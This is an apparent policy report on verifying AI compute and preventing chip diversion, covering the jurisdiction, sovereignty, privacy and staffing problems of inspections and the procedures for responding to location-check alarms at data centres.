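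Singapore's cooperation would mostly give a verifier access to paperwork. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but customers there used only about 1% of its chips, according to 2025 figures that Tham cites. A verifier would therefore find invoices in Singapore for chips installed elsewhere, and would need another government's permission to count those chips.

Companies reacted before the rule was published. On 13 November, bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). After the announcement, *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reported a call for more guidance and support for companies that now need licences.

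### Foreign law on national territory

A country can sometimes make rules about conduct abroad, but its officials cannot enforce them on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this distinction in the 1927 *Lotus* case. The American chip rule makes the distinction hard to maintain, because a Malaysian company may need a licence from Washington to transfer second-hand chips to another Malaysian company.

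The best defence of such rules is in Anwar's own remark. The buyer accepts the conditions along with the chip, and the United States can enforce them by refusing the next sale. American officials who need to enter a building can ask, as they did at Megaspeed, and the host state can send its own officers with them.

This defence is less convincing when the host government ends up doing the enforcement. Twelve days after Johari saw no law to use against Speedmatrix, the United States blacklisted the company and his ministry had operators told to stop dealing with it. Malaysia was acting on an American decision rather than its own finding. Operators can also face conflicting laws. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out foreign restrictions against them, so a Johor operator that evicts a Chinese tenant could be sued in a Chinese court.

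Foreign inspectors can also be spies. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons, relying heavily on experts lent by governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That year the UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. A compute verifier could copy that reform, but its inspectors may still be loyal to a government, and data centres hold a lot of information worth stealing.

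### A supplier that could watch or switch off

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that the technology to locate and remotely disable chips was mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such features, and China had a commercial reason to raise doubts because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But any country that runs public services on imported hardware could have the same worry.

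Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered a few days later in a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in off-switch would give attackers a weakness to exploit. He also rejected comparisons with a phone's tracking feature, because that is optional software that the owner controls.

Reber's second argument has since become harder to make because Nvidia now plans to require its Fleet Intelligence software for many cloud providers outside the United States. Those customers could not simply decline to be tracked. The program is still much less intrusive than a backdoor, since its code is public and Nvidia describes the data collection as read-only.

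A supplier can also cut off a customer without a backdoor. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An AI data centre similarly depends on foreign suppliers for firmware updates, spare parts and the service that checks whether a chip's certificates are still valid.

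Expiring chip licences would make this dependence much greater. Leaving out the off-switch, or sharing control over it, would answer the objection better than promising never to stop a country's chips, since a host state could not hold a future American president or a new owner of the company to that promise.

### Rules written by the states with the most compute

Nuclear policy has faced the same complaint for half a century. The NPT recognises only countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty's other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. India refused to join, and Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Brazil joined that year, but declared in its 2008 defence strategy that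 it would accept no further treaty restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

Governments made similar complaints about AI before the November rule. In 2024 France's AI commission said that President Biden's executive order contributed to "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities", as Bernabei and colleagues report. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund to build up the continent's own AI industry. That July, at their summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for AI governance that respects national sovereignty, is centred on the United Nations and helps developing countries gain access to the technology. The group includes Brazil and Indonesia, two of the countries later named in the American rule, and the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa.

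The exclusion for American companies gives these governments a better argument. Suppose two data centres in Johor each order 2,000 H100s. The first has a parent company in Seattle, so the supplier needs no licence and only has to report the sale. The second belongs to a company in Kuala Lumpur, so the supplier must apply to BIS, which may refuse. The American company can therefore promise its customers an earlier and more certain opening date, even if its local competitor has equally good security.

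Washington justifies the licences by saying that the five countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. An American parent company is also easier to prosecute, but the Super Micro case shows that an American headquarters doesn't guarantee compliance. BIS could instead exempt any operator that declares its chips and accepts audits, wherever its owners are, which would give Malaysian companies a reason to admit auditors.

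The best reply to the equity objection is to inspect every country in proportion to its compute. Based on 2025 figures for AI supercomputers, a verifier making 1,000 visits a year would make about 750 in the United States, 150 in China and 100 everywhere else. Inspections under the NPT have never come close to being proportional. In 1967, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA into American civilian facilities, to answer complaints that inspections would burden only their competitors. The other weapon states later made similar offers, but each decides which sites to put on its list.

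Inspecting every country equally would not remove the head start of countries that already have large models. If a treaty banned all new training above 10^25 FLOP, American companies would keep the larger models they already had, and a Brazilian developer could not train an equivalent. A treaty that also shared computing power would be fairer. The UN's AI Advisory Body has proposed "federated access" to compute, and Bernabei and colleagues describe an international agency that would spread the benefits of AI and check that developers follow the rules. It would take hard bargaining to settle how much compute the leading states would give away, and they have made no binding offer.

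### Secrets inside a data centre

An operator has to protect its customers' code and its own prices, and privacy law covers the personal data on its machines. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that verification features on chips should collect very little information, such as whether a run passed a compute threshold, and not the training data. However, one of their examples of limited information is a snapshot of a model's weights, which may be the operator's most valuable file. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying to train it.

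A verifier can learn a good deal without access to the operator's content by counting chips, checking their signatures and comparing fingerprints of traffic. Nuclear inspections have also gone ahead despite secrecy. In 2004 Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it had to protect the design. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a way to verify the uranium without giving inspectors a full view of the machines.

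Secrecy is harder to protect once a verifier combines its records. A year of power readings could tell a competitor when a cloud company won or lost a large customer. A list of every AI site and its chips would help thieves, hackers and, in a war, anyone choosing targets. Customer checks also collect the names of directors and beneficial owners, and laws such as Kenya's Data Protection Act restrict sending such personal data abroad. Coded identifiers reduce the problem, but the office that holds the key to them becomes a target.

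Governments will be most protective of military computers. IAEA agreements allow a state to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine reactors. An equivalent exemption for compute would be much more dangerous, since an operator could complete a prohibited run in an exempt building within months. One compromise would let the verifier count chips at military sites but not examine what they compute, and would set a low limit on how many chips a state could exempt.

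### Terms that could win consent

Reciprocity would help most with the objections about jurisdiction and equity. If Malaysia let foreigners inspect data centres in Johor, it could ask for inspections of American ones on the same terms, and for a seat on the inspection team. Most small states have no inspectors to send, so reciprocity would mean little without training. About 12 Malaysian trainees could cover all 117 of the country's projects if every project became a working site and a trainee spent a week with the auditors at each one every quarter. Anwar has said that foreign investors who want the government's help in protecting supply chains should pay for it, so a verifier should expect Malaysia to ask for its costs to be covered as well.

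A host government might accept inspectors from its own region more readily than American or Chinese ones. South-East Asian governments accepted a similar arrangement in their 1995 treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which allows a member to request a fact-finding mission to another. Argentina and Brazil went further with ABACC, their shared nuclear inspectorate. Neighbours may be reluctant to embarrass each other, though, so some inspectors should come from outside the region.

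The verifier should share its data with the host, as Johari has asked Washington to do. The IAEA has to tell each state its inspection results and the conclusions it draws from them. American law generally keeps export licence information confidential, but allows the government to release it when that serves the national interest. The verifier would still have to withhold the list of servers it planned to check, in case an official warned the operator.

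Reports limited to yes or no protect secrets well if the questions are fixed. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium from dismantled weapons and show only a green or red light, though they never put it into routine use. A compute device could similarly show only whether a site had stayed below 10^25 FLOP that quarter. But if the verifier could keep changing the threshold, it could halve the possible range with each question, and ten questions would narrow a total between zero and 10^26 FLOP to a range of about 10^23.

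A ban on remote shut-off removes the verifier's quickest way to stop a violation. If a treaty includes expiring licences, it could require any two of three bodies to sign them, such as the host government, a regional inspectorate and the international verifier. This would prevent Washington or Nvidia from stopping a country's chips alone, and the host from protecting a cheating operator alone. The treaty would still need a default for when the signers disagree or a server fails. A long grace period is safer for hospitals and banks that use the same chips, but it gives a cheat time to finish a run.

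A host should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Under the standard IAEA agreement, most disputes that the parties cannot settle go to a tribunal, with one arbitrator chosen by each side and a third chosen by those two. Companies on the American Entity List have a much weaker remedy. They can ask for removal, but a committee of American officials must agree unanimously. An appeal should not delay access to the chips, because an operator could use the delay to move them.

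An end date lets a host agree to a trial without giving up control for good. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Five years would be more sensible for compute, since thresholds and chips change quickly. The duty to declare chips could last a further year or two, to stop a government from collecting chips during the agreement and using them freely as soon as it ends.

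### Treaty, contract and condition of purchase

A government, a data centre operator or a buyer with an order to place could each agree to these terms, with very different effects.

| | Treaty | Contract | Condition of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The host state | The operator and an auditor, supplier or customer | The buyer, on the seller's or exporting government's terms |
| Who it covers | Everyone on the territory, once national law applies it | The parties who signed | The buyer, and later owners if export law follows the chip |
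| How to object | Negotiate, appeal or withdraw | Renegotiate, or go to court or arbitration | Decline to buy, or lobby the seller's government |
| Main weakness | Slow, and needs national legislation | Usually does not bind a second-hand buyer | Rests on the seller's market power |

Only a treaty obliges the host state itself to admit inspectors to every site, including those of operators that object. A government can also accept foreign law on its territory if the arrangement suits it. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data in the kingdom under their own laws, by agreement with the Saudi government. A contract is faster, and a data centre in Nairobi could admit auditors next month if a bank or large customer required it. However, a contract cannot override national law, so the government could still forbid the operator to send its records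 abroad.

A treaty that a government signs to keep its chip supply is generally valid. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of military force. When governments drafted the convention in the 1960s, several developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic pressure as well, but they settled for a separate declaration condemning it.

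Suppliers can also require buyers to join a treaty. In 1992 the main nuclear exporters agreed to require full IAEA safeguards from most buyers. In 2008 they exempted India, which had never joined the NPT, after an American campaign. The condition had persuaded some governments to accept inspections, and the exemption showed them that the suppliers would waive it for a country they wanted as a partner.

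Gulf states have accepted supply conditions in exchange for chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security rules more closely with those of the United States and to guard against diversion. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A country with that much money and an alliance Washington values can negotiate conditions that a small Kenyan cloud company could only accept or reject.

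Accepting a condition of purchase is closest to a free choice when the buyer hears about it before investing, could buy comparable chips elsewhere, and would lose only the new order by refusing. A company still looking for land in Johor meets the first and third tests. An operator that has already spent about $280 million on servers holding 10,000 H100s would have very little choice if refusing a new condition meant losing support for those machines. Cloud providers that already own Nvidia chips cannot yet tell whether the Fleet Intelligence requirement puts them in that position.

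Almost no buyer of advanced chips meets the second test. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Nvidia's main American rivals are subject to the same export law. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept the American terms on local production if it wanted to develop its chip industry. A government in that position may keep its word, but it will have strong reason to reconsider when another supplier appears.

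Purchase conditions are still worth using because they can start before any treaty exists and reach countries that have no regulator. Verifiers should treat them as temporary, tell buyers about them before they pay, and apply them equally to American companies. Governments that want lasting access should offer treaty terms while chip makers still have leverage, which Ansari thinks could last only until about 2032.

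## Responding to an alarm when the host state cannot investigate

An agreement to admit auditors matters most when a check fails and someone has to find out why. In early 2026 the FBI asked Indonesian police to help trace Nvidia chips. The police raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November. They found empty server racks and no AI chips, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the hardware (Soeriaatmadja, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026).

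Indonesia had police who could enter the building, but they could not determine from an empty rack where the chips had gone. Some host states would struggle even to enter the building.

### From a failed check to a finding

When a chip fails a location check or stops responding, the verifier can work through six steps, and needs the host state's authority only from the fourth step on.

1. Repeat the measurement. The verifier sends new challenges to the chip and its neighbours in the same server. It needs no further permission, because the operator accepted the checks when it joined the scheme or bought the chips.
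2. Question the operator. The verifier asks for an explanation, with repair slips and shipping records. The duty to answer comes from a treaty, an export licence or the purchase contract.
3. Direct a video check. An auditor abroad chooses servers while a technician films them. The same treaty, licence or contract has to provide for this, and an operator that rents its space may also need the landlord's consent.
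4. Visit. An operator can invite a private auditor in, but a foreign official needs the host government's agreement. If the operator refuses, only local police or courts can force the door.
5. Make a finding. A treaty body would decide whether the alarm is explained, unresolved or a violation. Without a treaty, BIS decides under American export law, and a supplier decides under its own contract.
6. Act. Seizing chips or closing the site takes the host state's authority. Everyone else has to act from outside the country.

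Avellar recommends a similar order for exported chips, starting with cheap timing checks and moving to video or site visits when something looks wrong. If the host has no inspectors, the supplier can sometimes make the visit, despite its conflict of interest. NVIDIA says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

Repeating the measurement is most useful if the verifier has kept the chip's earlier results. AI Frontiers points out that tampering with the timing may produce an absurdly wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which is itself a warning. But bad network routing can produce the same result without any tampering. A chip in Accra that has always taken 100 milliseconds to reply is probably on a bad route, but a sudden rise from 5 milliseconds to 100 needs an explanation.

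Visiting a site and making a finding have to be separate steps, as Malaysia's experience with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's affiliate there, shows. Officials had visited data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, but the trade ministry said that these were routine monitoring visits and had not cleared the company (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, 2026). Speedmatrix installs its own imported servers in rented data centres, so the owner of the building could let officials in without being able to account for the chips.

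Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed chose and pays the firm, just as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The census should therefore not settle the case, but independent auditors could use it as a list to check.

### How many alarms would need a visit

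If a country has 50,000 tracked chips, each checked once a day, and compliant chips fail one check in a thousand, there will be about 50 false alarms a day. If repeated measurements, questions and video settle 95% of them, two or three a day will still need a visit.

The number of chips, the failure rate and the 95% are all assumptions. Nvidia may know a real failure rate from the roughly 100,000 chips on its Fleet Intelligence system, but it does not appear to have published one. The table varies the failure rate and holds the other two figures fixed. It also assumes that a visit takes two people two days, including travel, and that an inspector works 200 days a year.

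| Honest chips that fail a daily check | False alarms a day | Visits a day | Visits a year | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.25 | 91 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.5 | 910 | 18 |
| 1% | 500 | 25 | 9,100 | 180 |

The verifier can cut the workload by grouping alarms. A broken cable can make every chip at a site fail at once, and one visit, or one call to the network company, would resolve all the alarms. Waiting for a second failure also helps. If failures on different days were unrelated, only about one honest chip every 20 days would fail twice in a row. In practice, failures are often related, because a rerouted connection keeps delaying replies until someone fixes it.

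A verifier who tracks each chip can tell theft from random failure sooner than one who looks only at the daily total of alarms. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips removes one eight-chip server every night. The site already produces about ten false alarms a day, so 18 alarms on the first day would look like chance. After ten days, the 80 removed chips would be failing every day, while most of the chips that raised false alarms would have recovered.

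Operators will also learn which explanations the verifier accepts. If it always accepts "sent for repair", smugglers will give that explanation for the chips they divert. Visiting one in a hundred of the alarms already settled remotely would make a false repair slip riskier and add only about one visit every two days.

### End-use checks and the Unverified List

The United States already investigates suspected diversion in countries where it has no police powers. In an end-use check, American officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of the agency's work. The checks require the host government's cooperation, and since October 2022 BIS has restricted companies whose governments don't cooperate.

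Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the policy's two deadlines. If officials cannot complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, which covers foreign parties it could not confirm as genuine. If the host government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much harsher Entity List. The law firm Torres Trade Law stresses that a company can therefore be put on the Entity List because of what its government did.

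An entry on the Unverified List is closer to a finding of "unresolved" than to a finding of wrongdoing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List* explains that sellers can no longer use licence exceptions for the listed company and need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence. According to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*, the company must give its physical address, declare what the goods are for, and agree to cooperate with American checks.

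The threat of listing has led at least one powerful government to cooperate. JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* reports that BIS added 31 Chinese companies to the list when it announced the policy, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. That December it removed about 25 Chinese companies after China's commerce ministry helped to complete checks. It also moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow was blocking checks on them. China had trade to protect and officials who could arrange visits, so its response is weak evidence of how a state without such officials would act. A one-person office may fail to answer, and BIS would still list the company. Naming a contact and consenting to checks in advance would prevent some of these cases.

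The two deadlines are too long for a limit on training. Together they last 120 days, and an operator with 10,000 H100s could complete four runs of 10^25 FLOP in that time.

BIS also has few people to send. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The table shows the fiscal year 2027 budget request from his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

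| BIS enforcement unit | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The numbers support Kessler's complaint about the shortage, though he was asking for money and so had a reason to describe it in strong terms. If the 25 officials abroad had to make the 910 visits in the false-alarm example, each would make about 36 a year for chips in a single country, on top of checks on every other controlled product. With 65 officials, each would make 14. The request also includes 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

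More staff may not be enough without a plan for using them. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 to 585 funded positions between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 but had no long-term workforce plan. Location checks on exported chips would add new leads to the cases BIS already draws from trade data, intelligence and tips. The checks could make the backlog worse unless someone outside BIS settles most of the false alarms first.

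### Pressure from outside the country

If the host state cannot seize chips or fine the operator, others can still put pressure on the operator. BIS can refuse licences or blacklist it, suppliers can stop selling to it or supporting its machines, and cloud customers can take their work elsewhere. Remote shut-off is not an option, since the location checks in the Chip Security Act would not create an off-switch, according to CAIS Action Fund.

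Supplier measures against a site also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose an operator has 6,000 H100s and one customer, renting 500 of them, is under suspicion. If the supplier withdraws security updates, it exposes the customers on the other 5,500 chips to attack. If it stops confirming the chips' certificates, those customers can no longer check that their confidential computing is genuine, and the verifier loses its remote evidence about the site.

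It makes sense to begin with the least damaging measures. A supplier could freeze new orders while an alarm is unresolved, since this would not affect existing customers at first. Cutting off support should wait for a finding. The operator could also suspend only the suspected customer, which would maintain service for other tenants and preserve any records of what the suspect ran.

Measures against a whole country have the widest effects. Besides import restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the American export control system. Either would affect every local buyer. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". His company profits from those sales, but the complaint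 is fair because an honest operator has little influence over its competitors or the country's customs service.

### Inspections that start automatically

Under most arms control agreements, somebody has to make an accusation before a special inspection takes place. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose removing that step for AI. Their article comes from the same Uppsala research sprint as Chennery and colleagues' comparison of inspectors, and describes a new treaty organisation with three layers:

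1. A monitoring network would continuously collect power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns of cloud use, and readings that operators volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others after an anomaly or a request from a member state.
3. A serious compute anomaly would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

The third layer is a response to the poor record of challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to demand one when the suspect has a great power behind it. The Chemical Weapons Convention fits that account. It has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and only a three-quarters vote of its executive council can stop one, yet no member appears to have requested one. States may also hold back because they might have to reveal intelligence sources, because an inspection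 that finds nothing would embarrass them, or because they can raise a suspicion privately.

The nearest precedent for using sensors is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose 337 monitoring facilities detect explosions. The treaty would allow inspections of events that the sensors detect, but it is not on track to enter into force, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Even if it did, a member would have to request each inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The Uppsala proposal therefore goes further than the treaty it draws on.

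With an automatic trigger, an inspection starts when failed checks reach a set threshold, not when diplomats decide to start one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the choice of threshold for later work. It can't be one failed check, because 50 false alarms a day would lead to about 18,000 inspections a year in one country. A better rule might start an inspection when 1% of a site's chips fail their checks three days in a row. An operator with 10,000 H100s could then keep 99 chips away from the site without triggering an inspection, but those chips would need eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

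This rule would catch missing chips but not prohibited work on chips that stay in place. To detect such work, the trigger would have to use power readings or cloud records, which have much higher error rates. A host state without a regulator may also have no grid data to contribute.

An automatic demand for inspection should be easier for a host state to accept than an accusation by a rival, particularly if many countries receive such demands, but the host can still refuse. In 1993 the IAEA itself demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. The government refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The refusal was informative, but inspectors never got the access they had asked for.

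Staffing would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. A verifier could keep the expensive specialists at headquarters and send technicians who can count servers, test signatures and examine seals.

### Three sites in one country

An invented country can show how the methods fit together. It has no AI regulator and isn't one of the five countries for which the United States now requires chip licences. It has joined a treaty that bans undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and has agreed to admit auditors from an international verifier. Its three data centres all use H100s. The table applies the same assumptions as before, including 40% utilisation and one kilowatt per chip.

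| Site | H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | False alarms a day | Alarms needing a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MW, run by an American cloud company | 40,000 | 7 days | 40 | 2 a day |
| 6 MW, state-backed | 6,000 | 48 days | 6 | 1 every 3 days |
| 2 MW, private | 2,000 | 145 days | 2 | 1 every 10 days |

One morning, 500 chips at each site stop replying.

At the 40 MW site, the company probably finds the cause first, because its engineers monitor the machines constantly. The verifier would station two auditors there rather than send them twice a day, so they could check the affected servers that afternoon. If the company refused to explain, BIS could demand records from the company's American headquarters without involving the host state. Timing checks, customer records and sampled counts work well at this site.

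It is much harder to know what 40,000 chips are computing. Even under the best conditions Kimpson and colleagues found for measuring power, with the declared work rerun for comparison, about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year could stay hidden, more than seven times the treaty limit. The largest gap is the company's own research, where it is its own customer. Other governments would also have to trust Washington to investigate an American firm. A failure would show up as customer hours and idle hours that don't add up to the installed capacity, or as a new model that no declared run could have produced.

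The state-backed site is smaller and more worrying. It draws less than 10 MW, the level at which satellites reliably find data centres, so the verifier learned of it from Nvidia's sales records and the government's own declaration. When the 500 chips stop responding, the ministry in charge may reply that the chips are now at a military laboratory and decline a video check. The treaty gives auditors a right to visit, but only officials of that same government could enforce it.

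Quarterly visits would not be enough even if the ministry always cooperated, because a 48-day run could fit between two visits. The most useful equipment would be a sealed power meter that international technicians install and the verifier reads from abroad. The verifier could still miss a run that the operator disguised, or any work on the chips in the military laboratory.

Signs of failure at this site would include power readings that look like a training run when none was declared, a public agency with no results to show for its hours, or repeatedly postponed visits. The treaty body could then record the alarm as unresolved, and suppliers could freeze new orders. Losing cloud customers would matter little to a site that serves its own government. BIS's two deadlines would leave the operator enough time to complete two runs before the process of blacklisting it began.

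The 2 MW site belongs to a small hosting company that bought half its chips second-hand. The 500 silent chips are a quarter of its capacity, and the cause may be a failed cooling unit and an engineer on holiday. A local accountant accredited by the verifier could open a few servers on camera while a specialist abroad requests a signature from each chip. Since the site needs 145 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, a quarterly visit would fall during any run of that size. A power meter is also more informative here than at the other two sites, because the work it could miss in a year is well below the treaty limit, again provided that the verifier can rerun the declared work.

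If nobody updated the register after the second-hand purchase, the 1,000 resold chips would still be listed at their previous owner's address, and the alarm would appear to come from there, perhaps in another country. The single responsible body that CSET recommends would prevent this. It could also add up work across the three sites. A customer renting 1,100 H100s at each site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 88 days, but each operator would see only a third of the run.

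If the hosting company had never declared itself and had kept its chips off the internet, there would be no alarm. The remaining clues would be 2,000 shipped chips that no site had reported, an electricity account with a steady 2 MW load, and whatever an employee chose to tell a foreign agency.
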